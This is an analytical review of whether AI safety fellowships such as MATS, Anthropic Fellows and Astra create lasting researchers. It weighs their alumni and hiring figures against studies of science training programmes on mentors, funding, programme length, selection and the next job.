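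A rough calculation suggests that range restriction could hide a weak link between coding scores and later performance in MATS's data, but probably not a strong one. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the overall judgement behind admissions has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, which is generous. If coding scores had a correlation of 0.2 with performance among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted to the three programmes would be about 0.05, 0.06 and −0.02, which is consistent with the data. A correlation of 0.3 among all applicants would fall to 0.17, 0.18 and 0.11 among those admitted, which is hard to reconcile with MATS's average of −0.09.

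MATS is more careful about the effects of selection in *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, which compares the combined score with a five-hour research engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI gave to some finalists. Among the 87 who completed the test, the correlation was 0.05 (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26). MATS notes that all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection and that the correlation among all applicants would probably be higher.

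Range restriction also affects less selective programmes, but to a smaller degree. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* covers a student-run fellowship. In the discussion of that study, the organisers acknowledged that range restriction might have affected the academic terms when they admitted about 15 of roughly 40 interviewees. It was less of a concern in the spring, when they admitted most applicants.

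The coding scores may therefore be useful for screening out people who cannot program but of little help in choosing between two strong applicants. MATS's application guide for the winter 2027 programme still lists a coding assessment of three to five hours for people who reach that stage of the experimental track.

### Testing selection properly

A better test would need performance data on people with a wider range of scores. The Texas medical school provided such data when it had to admit students it had rejected. MATS could collect similar data by reserving some places for applicants who look promising but did poorly on the coding test. It could also hide the coding scores from mentors until they have chosen fellows, although their choices would still somewhat favor high scorers if the scores reflect abilities that mentors notice in other ways.

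People who had not chosen the fellows, and did not know their scores, would then need to judge the research. Several judges could read each project, which would reduce the effect of one lenient judge. About 190 fellows would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, so two cohorts of the present size would be enough. The same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 would require nearly 800 fellows.

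An evaluator could instead follow everyone who applied, including those MATS turned down, and record who later publishes or works in AI safety. This avoids range restriction in the scores, but high scorers are more likely to get a place, and the place itself may help them. The evaluator would have to separate how well the score predicts later work from the effect of the programme.

### Comparing fellows with the waiting list

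Thomas-Walters argues that if MATS cannot tell which of its better applicants will do well, the people who narrowly miss a place should be quite similar to those who narrowly get one. As evidence, Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. When the researcher rated them again later, the average had hardly changed, but individual ratings had often moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The researcher had first rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average".

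She proposes a cutoff comparison using application scores that programmes already hold. This would be difficult at MATS. The combined score decides who reaches the final stage, but mentors almost never rank the lowest scorers who get there. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff therefore both have almost no chance of a place, and comparing them would not show the fellowship's effect. Places are decided later, when each mentor ranks a separate list, and most mentors take only one or two people.

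The simplest alternative is to compare the 120 people who received offers in summer 2026 with the 63 on the waiting list. With groups this small, an evaluator could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. For example, if 75 per cent of those with offers later worked in the field, the rate on the waiting list would have to be about 55 per cent or lower. If the programme raised the rate by 10 points, the evaluator probably couldn't distinguish that effect from chance.

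Combining about four cohorts of the same size would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points, and MATS now runs three a year. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about fifteen cohorts. MATS also has application records going back to the sixth programme, so an evaluator could start with people who applied two years ago instead of waiting for new applicants.

Two biases would remain. Mentors preferred the people they chose, so those with offers would probably have done somewhat better even without the programme, which would inflate the measured effect. But some people on the waiting list may get a place after others decline or join a different fellowship, and MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times before, which would shrink the effect.

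A lottery among the best applicants would remove the first bias, but Kidd opposes one. He thinks advanced AI may be only a few years away and weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. In addition, mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing whom they work with, and the outcomes he cares about most take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters answers that her proposal avoids these problems because it uses past decisions and wouldn't require any mentor to take a different fellow.

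An organiser of ML4Good, which also trains people for AI safety, objected that even for judging past decisions, a comparison of borderline applicants would never include the best participants. The organiser said the programme is run mainly for the three best in each group, who may achieve more than all the others combined. Thomas-Walters, replying to a similar point from another commenter, argued that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither she nor the organiser gave data on this. A comparison of borderline applicants would still help decide whether MATS should grow, because the people it would add are now on the waiting list.

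Kidd says that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results, and that MATS is working on its own updated analysis.

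## Anthropic Fellows and the alumni of nine AI safety fellowships

MATS fellows work with mentors from many organisations and then have to find a job. All the mentors in the Anthropic Fellows Program work for Anthropic, an AI developer that also hires many of the fellows.

Anthropic launched its Fellows programme as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, due to start in March 2025. It was aimed mainly at mid-career engineers and other technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety. Anthropic hoped every fellow would produce a research paper as first or joint first author. For the October 2025 cohort, it offered a stipend of $2,100 a week for two months, with four more months if the work was going well. By 2026 the programme lasted four months. Anthropic now pays fellows $3,850 a week and gives each about $15,000 a month for computing. Mentors propose projects, and fellows choose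 one and develop it with their mentors.

### Papers and job offers

In March, Anthropic was still using the figures from its January 2026 advertisement. In June, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) gave a wider range for job offers. The autumn figures come from Anthropic's call for its January 2027 cohort.

| Date (2026) | Research output | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
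| January and March | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| June | Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers | 25 to 50% received a full-time offer |
| Autumn | Over 65% published work | Over 35% joined |

The hiring figures measure different things, so the apparent decline may not be real. If 42 per cent of fellows received an offer and 85 per cent of those accepted, about 36 per cent would join, so "over 40" and "over 35" could both describe the same fellows. The range of 25 to 50 per cent, which would be three to six offers in a cohort of 12, probably reflects differences between cohorts.

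The figures on papers are not comparable either, because someone may have produced a paper but not yet published it. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, so most joined after the small pilot. Some may still have been working on their projects when Anthropic calculated the 65 per cent. MATS's latest cohorts seem less productive for the same reason.

Nobody can yet say how many Anthropic fellows will stay in research. If the pilot ran to schedule, its fellows finished around September 2025, only 15 months ago. Anthropic says it has also helped many fellows find safety work at other organisations, but it gives no number, so the total share who stayed in the field is unknown.

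### The fellowship as a job trial

Anthropic chooses fellows much as a company chooses staff. Applicants for the October 2025 cohort completed a 90-minute coding test, a technical interview, a short research discussion and a five-hour take-home project, and Anthropic called their referees. It asks for people interested in a full-time job at the company, and tells them that doing well may show they would be a good fit. A staffing partner employed the October 2025 fellows, so Anthropic could end this job trial by not making an offer.

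This is probably a good way to hire. Application data predicted MATS mentors' ratings only weakly, and a company that has watched someone do research for four months should know much more than it could learn from interviews. But a job offer at the end mainly shows that the fellow and the company suited each other, and the fellow might have become a safety researcher without the fellowship.

Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, argues that a placement adds someone to the field only if the person would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would have filled the job. She audited 17 programmes, including Anthropic Fellows, and found that none had published a comparison group or any evidence on who else might have filled the jobs. The closest evidence she found came from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which reported 15 headhunting placements where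 the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

Suppose Anthropic hires 35 of 100 fellows, but would have filled 25 of those posts with equally good people from its ordinary applicants. The fellowship would then have helped fill ten extra posts, and some of those ten fellows might otherwise have done safety research elsewhere. The fellowship's effect would be much larger if Anthropic hired everyone who was good enough, because fellows would not be taking posts from other people.

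In a 2025 advertisement for someone to run Anthropic Fellows, Anthropic said that the programme and others like it had recently led to most of its Alignment Science team's papers and new hires. The team relies on fellowships for recruitment, but it may have hired fewer people by other routes as a result.

The fellowship is most likely to add researchers when it takes people whom ordinary recruitment would have screened out. Anthropic does not require a doctorate, machine-learning experience or published papers, and says that physicists and mathematicians have done well. A physicist with no record in machine learning might never have got an interview for a research job, but an experienced machine-learning engineer probably would have. It would help to know how many of the fellows Anthropic hired had little or no record in machine learning.

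The stipend and computing budget come to about $125,000 per fellow over four months, or roughly $360,000 per hire if 35 per cent of fellows are hired. If the program adds 10 researchers per 100 fellows, each added researcher costs about $1.25 million. As at MATS, some of this money pays for useful research. In one project, fellows found that a model can pass on traits, such as a preference for owls, to another model through data that seems unrelated to those traits.

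In November 2026 Anthropic invited applications for the Anthropic Residency, a version of its fellowship for professors, company founders and senior engineers. It lasts between six weeks and six months and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Like the early phage course, it is for accomplished people who want to change fields.

### Astra and its several employers

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that hosts AI safety organisations, runs a similar programme, the Astra Fellowship, with mentors from many employers. It lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month. Fellows doing experimental research also get about $15,000 a month for computing. Constellation expects many fellows to join the organisations that take part.

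Constellation reports that over 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort "are now working full-time in AI safety roles". A 2026 forum post, also called *Astra Fellowship*, says that 80 per cent "landed" such roles after the programme. The first figure covers only people still in these roles, while the second could include people who have since left. Neither source gives the size of the cohort or explains how Constellation traced people.

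Some of Astra's alumni followed the job-trial pattern. During the fellowship, Michael Chen worked with METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and he joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Aryan Bhatt joined Redwood Research, where his mentor worked, and now runs a team there. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean instead helped found the AI Futures Project with Daniel Kokotajlo, whom they had first worked with through Astra. Founders create jobs instead of competing for existing ones, so they are less likely to have displaced anyone. Bhatt, Lifland and Dean have since become Astra mentors. Constellation chose these examples for its recruitment page, though, so they are probably among its best.

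The results of the two programmes are not fully independent. Constellation manages applications and interviews for Anthropic Fellows and runs its Berkeley workspace, and some mentors on Astra's list take part through the Anthropic or OpenAI fellowships. Adding up the alumni each programme reports could therefore count some people twice.

### Clay's 647 profiles

Christopher Clay assembled the largest set of alumni records covering several programmes for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships that could lead directly to a job. The nine include MATS; GovAI, which specialises in AI governance; Talos, which places people in European policy work; and Tarbell, which supports journalists. They do not include Anthropic Fellows or Astra.

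About 80 per cent of alumni appeared to be working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Clay produced this figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement, rather than a formal definition, to decide who counted. Clay calls it a rough indication and agreed with a commenter that it would be surprising if all nine fellowships kept people in the field as well as MATS does. The figure also includes people in policy and journalism, so the share doing research must be lower.

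Clay could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and estimates that they make up at most half of all alumni. The 218 MATS profiles fit this estimate, since MATS had trained 446 fellows by January 2026. Alumni who have left AI safety have less reason to list the fellowship than those who want another job in the field. If the dataset covers half of alumni, and the rest are half as likely to work in AI safety, the overall share would be 60 per cent. The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship, which would further inflate the share Clay found if they were counted as working in the field.

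Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, thinks the true share is unlikely to be much above 80 per cent and could well be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes. She adds that a fellowship that admits less committed people may keep fewer of them but has more room to change their careers, a trade-off the AEA's summer directors also faced.

### Fellows who do more than one fellowship

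Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 (11.1 per cent) afterwards, so at least 13 had done both.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
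| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of alumni went on to another fellowship, since all nine should prepare people for a job. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a fellowship provides money and mentoring for a career change, and that some people need six months of that support while others need three. Even two twelve-week fellowships together are much shorter than the time the NIH associates had.

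Some of the data fit the idea that people use several programmes as one longer training. MATS fellows were about twice as likely to have done another fellowship before MATS as after it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Thirteen people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, a part-time programme that *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* describes as the default entry point. Another nine had moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp. Most MATS fellows also stay for the extension, so they have less need of another programme. But the figure for later fellowships is also low because many MATS fellows finished recently and have had little time to start one.

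People may instead take a second fellowship because they cannot get a job. Żurek reports that organisations have too few experienced researchers to supervise juniors, so they hire people who need little supervision. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes a career change that began with about seven months spent mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. At Talos, 11 people had done another fellowship before and 12 did one afterwards, which does not suggest a clear progression towards more advanced programmes.

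Both explanations can apply to the same person. Constellation has recruited MATS alumni for Astra's governance stream, and says candidates from established programmes often lack the strategic thinking and initiative that full-time jobs require. A second fellowship might teach those skills, but a fellow might also have learned them in a junior job if anyone had offered one.

If fellows were usually queueing for jobs, more than 11 per cent would probably do another fellowship. The true figure is probably higher, because some people had only just finished and others may not list every fellowship. It also excludes people who applied for a second fellowship and were turned down. Organisers could distinguish training from queueing by asking applicants who have already done a fellowship whether they had looked for a job and what they still needed to learn.

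### Jobs at frontier companies outside safety teams

A commenter on the dataset asked how many alumni now work for frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, and how many of them work on capabilities, or making the models more powerful. The worry is that a safety fellowship might train people who then speed up development of the systems it was meant to make safer. Clay had earlier estimated that 4.5 per cent of alumni, or around 30 people, worked at these companies, excluding those explicitly on safety teams.

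The share working on capabilities could be lower, because some of the 30 may work on security, policy or administration. It could also be higher, because the estimate comes from the same LinkedIn sample, and a title such as "member of technical staff" does not show what someone works on.

Even an exact figure would not show whether fellowships had increased the number of people in these jobs. If 4.5 in every 100 fellows join a frontier company outside its safety teams, but 10 would have done so without a fellowship, the programmes have moved people away from such work. If only 2 would have done so, the programmes have moved people towards it. The commenter also said the net effect could go either way.

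The question matters more for Anthropic Fellows, since over a third of them join a frontier company. Anthropic says these people work full-time on AI safety. But USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks for reinforcement learning and for machine-learning systems and performance alongside the safety track. In another Anthropic programme, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, experts in subjects such as law and philosophy spend four months helping to evaluate, improve and apply the capabilities of Claude models. Counting everyone called an Anthropic fellow as an AI safety researcher would therefore overstate the gain to the field.

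## Which features of a programme go with lasting careers

The programmes described so far differ in length, mentoring, pay, admissions and what participants did next. The table compares ten of them.

| Programme | Length | Mentor or teacher | Route to the next post | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REU | About 10 weeks | Faculty member | Student applies for doctorates | Similar unsuccessful applicants | 48% more likely to pursue a STEM doctorate (relative) |
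| AEA summer programme | 7 to 8 weeks | Economists at the host university | Student applies for doctorates, with advice | Applicants who did not attend | +26 points on completing a doctorate, more plausibly about +10 |
| High-school STEM summers | 1 or 6 weeks | Course staff | College applications a few months later | Lottery | About +11.5 points on STEM degrees for each length |
| CeMENT | 2 days | Senior economist in a small group | Already in a post, awaiting tenure | Lottery | More women stayed in academia and got tenure at top institutions |
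| NIH associates | 2 to 3 years | NIH scientist | Jobs at growing medical schools | Interviewed applicants who did not attend, reweighted | +17 points on a first job in research, +19 on a last one |
| Phage course | 3 weeks | Founder of the field | Most already had research careers | None | 23% of early students became recognised in the field |
| Russell Sage institute | 8 days to 2 weeks | Leading behavioural economists | Ordinary economics posts | None | Most leaders in the field attended, according to the funder |
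| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, part-time | Project lead, sometimes inexperienced | Own search | None | 8 of 101 plausibly changed career |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, usually extended by 6 to 12 months | Researcher at a company, non-profit or government institute | Own search, often with a mentor's reference | None | 75% of alumni work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Anthropic researcher | Job offer from the host | None | Over 35% joined Anthropic |

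We can't tell from the table which features matter. The longest programme has one of the best-supported effects, but a two-day workshop also changed careers. The programme with the most direct route into a job has no comparison group. The studies also measure different outcomes, from earning a bachelor's degree to the job held at the end of a career. Studies of single features are more useful, although most concern doctorates or postdoctoral posts, the temporary research jobs many scientists take after a doctorate.

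### Length

Undergraduates who do research for longer are more likely to stay in science. *Undergraduate research experiences broaden diversity in the scientific workforce* (Hernandez, Woodcock and colleagues, 2018) compared students who did research with a faculty mentor with similar students who did none. Those who did research for at least 10 hours a week over two or more semesters or summers were more likely to finish a science degree and to get into a graduate programme in science. Six years after graduating, they were also more likely to be working in science or training for it. Doing less research than that did not seem to affect whether students stayed.

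This threshold combines hours worked with calendar time. Two 15-week semesters at 10 hours a week come to 300 hours. A ten-week summer at 40 hours a week comes to 400, but it counts as only one summer. If only total hours matter, a full-time summer is long enough. It may be too short if students need to spend months on a problem or return to it after a failure.

Students also decide whether to continue, which could produce the same pattern even if research had no effect. Suppose 100 students try research for a semester. Half are keen on science, and 80 per cent of them will stay in science however much research they do. The other half are less sure, and 40 per cent of them will stay. If 45 of the keen students and 15 of the others return for a second semester, 70 per cent of the returners will stay in science, compared with 45 per cent of those who stopped after one. Matching students on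 their traits at the start does not solve this, because many find out whether they like research only by doing it. The same sorting makes a single semester look less useful than it is, since most of the keen students have gone on to a second.

Gilmore, Vieyra and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship between Undergraduate Research Participation and Subsequent Research Performance*, tested research skill instead of following careers. They asked 58 new graduate students at three American universities to write a research proposal and then revise it at the end of their first year. Two trained raters scored ten aspects of each proposal, including experimental design and use of earlier literature, from 0 to 3. On the first version, students who had done research as undergraduates averaged 12.7 out of 30, and the others averaged 10.1. On the revised version, the averages were 14.4 and 12.6, a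 difference that could be due to chance.

Gilmore and colleagues also looked at how long the undergraduate research had lasted, how much control students had over it, how many people they worked with and whether it was compulsory. Length had the clearest link with the scores, with a correlation of 0.29 for the first proposal and 0.28 for the revised one. The first correlation means that length accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in scores, but with so few students, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.54.

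Even this modest link may overstate the benefit of a longer stay. Only 36 students reported how long their research had lasted, but the correlations include up to 47 people. The other 11 had apparently done no research and were counted as zero semesters, so part of the correlation reflects the difference between doing some research and doing none.

Students who scored in the top quarter more often described choosing their own research question from the start. Gilmore and colleagues could not separate the effect of this freedom from the effect of the research's length, and they note that supervisors may give more freedom to students who are already skilled. Everyone they tested was in graduate school, so the study cannot show whether longer experience keeps people in research.

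In the table, only the high-school summer programmes and the NIH programme offer some evidence on the effect of length, and neither shows that a longer stay keeps more people in the field.

### Mentors

Able students tend to seek out able mentors, so a famous scientist's students might have done well with anyone. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, tried to separate the effect of teaching from students' talent by studying the expulsion of professors from German universities. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most professors. Mathematics departments lost 41 of their 224 professors in 1933 and 1934. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while Munich and Hamburg lost none. The expulsions therefore changed the quality of teaching for reasons unrelated to the students' talent.

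Waldinger followed 690 people who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He rated each professor by citations to papers published between 1925 and 1932, and each department by the average of its professors, so losing an above-average professor lowered a department's rating. He then compared the change in students' results at departments affected by the expulsions with the change at other departments over the same years.

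Waldinger found that an increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised a student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points, against an overall rate of 19 per cent. The same increase raised the chance of having any citations by 16 points, against an overall rate of 30 per cent.

These results concern whole departments, not individual mentors. A student who stayed at Göttingen lost lecturers, contacts, well-known referees and perhaps a supervisor. Students could also move, and on average they changed university about once. If the best students avoided the depleted departments, some of the estimated effect would be due to selection. These students typically spent about three years on a dissertation, so the results do not show how much a mentor can do in a summer.

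Nearby teachers and colleagues seem to matter most to people who are new to research. *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study of the same expulsions, found that professors' productivity depended on the quality of their co-authors but not on the quality of their local colleagues. The study suggests that young researchers differ because they do not yet have a professional network outside their university. Many fellows don't have one either.

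Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied individual mentors, using data on 37,157 mentors and students. They grouped mentors with similar records on 11 measures, including citations, publications and number of students. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Ma and colleagues reasoned that the mentors in each group would have attracted equally talented students, because nobody yet knew who would win. After further adjustments, students of future prizewinners were about twice as likely as the other mentors' students to win a prize, and 1.4 times as likely to be elected to the US National Academy of Sciences.

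But students may recognise a good mentor before a prize committee does. A student who visits two laboratories with similar publication records can still see which has the more exciting project. A mentor who becomes famous can also nominate former students for prizes. Ma and colleagues checked that the two groups of students were similar by comparing their first jobs, which were at universities of similar rank. Both groups also went on to supervise about the same number of students. This supports the matching, but it also means that working with a future prizewinner made no visible difference to the outcomes closest to staying in research.

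In the same data, students did better when their mentor had fewer students. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) found a related pattern among 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. It measured a mathematician's success by how many students they went on to train. Students whose mentors trained fewer than three people over their careers later trained 37 per cent more people than expected. When mentors trained ten or more, their early students trained 29 per cent more people than expected, and their late students trained 31 per cent fewer.

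Malmgren and colleagues suggest two explanations, both of which fit their data. Mentors with many students may have had less time for each one as their careers went on, or students who hoped to train many people themselves might have sought out these mentors early in the mentors' careers.

Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, used records from chemistry, physics and neuroscience to study who stayed in academic science. They counted anyone who supervised at least one trainee within 25 years of graduating as having stayed. Among those who graduated in the early 1990s, people trained in the largest quarter of research groups were 30 to 40 per cent less likely to stay than people trained in the smallest quarter. Among those who stayed, people trained in large groups had more citations and more trainees. Ranking mentors by their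 most successful students would therefore favour large groups, even if those groups lost more people.

Competition for the mentor's time could explain the losses, but so could gaps in the data. Xing and colleagues used an online family tree of scientists filled in by volunteers. They may list every student of a famous scientist, including those who left research. An obscure mentor may appear only because a former student became a scientist and added the link. Small groups would then seem to lose fewer people than they did. Similar gaps in the mathematicians' records could explain part of Malmgren's result.

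Of these studies, only Waldinger's goes far towards separating good mentoring from good students choosing good mentors.

### Money

A stipend can let someone do research who could not otherwise afford to, or give someone already in research more time or freedom. The best studies of funding look at people already in research, especially applicants for the NIH's F32 fellowship, which pays for postdoctoral training in a sponsor's laboratory. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH's institutes mostly fund the ones with the best scores.

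Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, compared applicants from 1980 to 2000 on either side of the funding cutoff. They found that a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20 per cent.

Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) argue in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* that a cutoff comparison does not suit these awards because institute staff often depart from the scores. Staff may skip a well-scored proposal that does not fit their institute's priorities and fund one with a worse score. About one in eight applicants between 1996 and 2008 received a decision that did not match the ranking. Heggeness and colleagues also point out that institutes made separate decisions in each funding round, whereas Jacob and Lefgren grouped applicants by institute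 and year.

This objection may be too strong, because a cutoff comparison can allow for some exceptions as long as the chance of an award still jumps at the cutoff. Mixing several funding rounds is a more serious problem, because it can put the cutoff in the wrong place for many applicants.

Heggeness and colleagues used review scores and other traits to match 9,276 fellowship winners with similar applicants among 5,000 who did not win. They checked who later won an R01 grant from the NIH. Before matching, 20.4 per cent of the winners and 12.2 per cent of the others had received one, a gap of about 8 percentage points. After matching, the estimated effect of the fellowship was between 2.6 and 4.6 points. Differences between the applicants therefore seem to explain roughly half of the original gap, or somewhat more.

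An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018), estimated a larger effect of 4.6 to 6.1 points. Even the newer estimates may be too high. Staff read the whole application, including a summary of the reviewers' comments, and may have noticed promise that the score and the other recorded traits did not capture.

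An award cost about $49,000 in 2008. At that price, each additional R01 winner cost between about $1.1 million and $1.9 million, or more if fellows held an award for several years. Each additional researcher may have cost less, because someone can stay in research without winning an R01.

The effects are probably modest because applicants who miss out on a fellowship can often find other funding. According to Heggeness and colleagues, they typically look for a job on a mentor's grant, a place on a training grant or money from a foundation, or they apply again. In an earlier working paper, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren also suggest that researchers who lose an NIH grant may turn to another source. If so, these studies mainly compare one way of paying a researcher with another. Suppose 95 of 100 applicants will be doing research next year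 whether or not they win. Even if a fellowship keeps the other five in research, it raises that share by only 5 points.

*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared young medical scientists in Russia who won these grants with rejected applicants and found that the winners' publications and citations grew no faster.

A stipend may matter more to newcomers who would have to give up a salary. Fewer than half of the MATS alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have come without one, whereas AI Safety Camp, which is part-time, fills its places while paying few participants. Pay therefore probably affects who can attend a full-time programme. None of these studies shows whether the people a stipend brings in are more or less likely to stay than those who would have come anyway.

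### Selection

Choosing people who already have research experience can make a programme's alumni look more successful, as it did at the NIH. Choosing among people who have already passed a demanding selection is much harder.

In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues tried to predict the success of people who attended American programmes that combine a medical degree with a doctorate and aim to produce doctors who do research. They used national data on 4,659 alumni and more detailed records on 593 graduates of two medical schools. Their predictors were college grades, medical admission test scores, age at college graduation, time between college and the programme, sex, race and ethnicity. For the two schools, they also had the admissions committees' overall scores.

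None of these measures, separately or together, predicted how people performed during training. They also didn't predict how much research graduates later did or whether they worked in places suited to research. This remained true when Brass and colleagues compared only the top and bottom fifths.

These results cover only people who were admitted, so even the bottom fifth had been strong enough to get in. The same range restriction affects the results for the coding test at MATS. The findings still suggest that small differences in grades or test scores are a poor reason to choose one strong applicant over another.

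The evidence is mixed on who benefits most from a place, as opposed to who will succeed. Eagan and colleagues estimated similar effects for participants and non-participants, whereas among NIH applicants who had published nothing, those from top medical schools seem to have gained more than the rest. But the NIH result is about publications, and someone whose output rose a lot might have stayed in research anyway.

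### The next post

Much of a programme's lasting effect seems to come from getting people into the next stage of their career. The AEA programme seems to have worked mainly by getting more students to start doctorates, the NIH's by getting more doctors into a first research job, and the high-school programmes largely by changing which colleges students attended. CeMENT participants already had jobs and needed to keep them. In every case, the decision or posts ahead of participants would have existed without the programme.

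Anthropic Fellows has the shortest route to a job, because its mentors' employer can hire fellows directly. This reduces the risk that a good fellow finishes the programme and finds no job. But the evidence that it produces researchers who would not otherwise have become researchers is weaker than the evidence for the AEA's summer programme, whose students had to apply for doctorates themselves.

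Studies of mentors give some support to the idea that the next post matters. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) examined 18,856 researchers, mainly in neuroscience and related fields, who had trained as both graduate students and postdocs. Their postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than their graduate mentors. A postdoctoral mentor is usually the last one before a permanent post, and may be better placed to help someone get it. But mentors can also judge postdocs on their record, so selection may be stronger at that stage.

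More money for training does not help much if there are too few posts afterwards. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* looked at biomedical postdocs before and after the US government decided in 1997 to increase NIH funding. Their productivity changed little, but compared with people in other fields they spent longer in postdoctoral jobs and waited longer for permanent ones. Xing and colleagues found that the share of trainees who went on to supervise others had been falling since the 1970s in all three sciences they studied. A shortage of academic posts is a more likely explanation than mentoring becoming worse in all three at once.

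No study has tested the effect of giving participants their next post separately from the effect of training them. To do so, a programme would have to train all participants in the same way, then give some of them a job or a doctoral place and leave the others to find their own.

### Ranking the five features

Judged by the quality of the evidence, the order is mentors, money, the next post, length and selection.

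Mentors rank first because Waldinger's study used a change that students did not choose and followed them throughout their careers. The study supports placing newcomers among good researchers, but not any particular way of mentoring them. Money ranks second because two large studies of NIH fellowships, using different methods, both found modest benefits. Those benefits were for people already in research, so the evidence on stipends for newcomers is much weaker.

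The post a fellow takes next ranks third. It helps explain the results of several of the better-studied programmes, but the evidence is indirect. Programme length ranks fourth because people who like research tend to stay longer, and the studies that favour longer programmes could not correct for this. Selection ranks last because nobody has shown which applicants benefit most from a place.

This order is a poor guide to the size of the effects. Having a job to go to after the fellowship may well matter more than money, since even well-paid and well-taught fellows cannot stay in a field that has no jobs for them.

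These features usually occur together. The NIH associates had two or three years, excellent mentors, a salary, talented peers and a growing job market. An F32 fellowship provides money, a sponsor, some independence and a line on a CV. An extension at MATS provides more time, pay and mentoring.

The effect of a mentor is especially hard to separate from the effect of the next post. A good mentor can teach someone to choose a research question, but can also write a reference, make an introduction or offer a job. Some of the effect Waldinger measured may have come from students losing connections when well-known professors had to leave. Anthropic provides its fellows with mentors, stipends and often their next posts.

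Even in the high-school trial, the six-week programme gave more help with college applications than the one-week programme did. If it had clearly done better, that help, rather than its length, could have been the reason.

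## What the evidence implies for AI safety talent

A fellowship can teach someone to do research, but somebody then has to employ them. In 2026, AI safety fellowships are training several people for each advertised research job, and employers report having too few experienced staff to supervise more juniors. Funders therefore have to judge whether another fellowship place would add a researcher or only another candidate for the same jobs.

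### Fellows and jobs in 2026

About 20 AI safety research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, according to Kairos and Constellation (2026), which both run training programmes in the field. Roughly seven other fellowships, for roles such as communications and programme management, will train about 300.

Żurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reports that many of the research fellowships admit fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. The Pivotal fellowship typically admits about 3 per cent. These rates make entry look harder than it is, because people apply to several programmes. If every fellowship admitted 3 per cent, 2,250 places would attract 75,000 applications. Assuming each person sent five, 15,000 people would be competing, and about one in eight would get a place somewhere. Żurek also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for.

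*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures are based on informed guesses for each organisation, made from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work.

The true number is probably higher. The 2025 analysis lists 85 technical staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, found roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI. Mentat warns, however, that the definition of safety work is unclear. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, now have full-time AI safety jobs. That is almost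 as many people as the 2025 analysis counted in the whole field. Kairos and Constellation put the number of researchers at "a few thousand".

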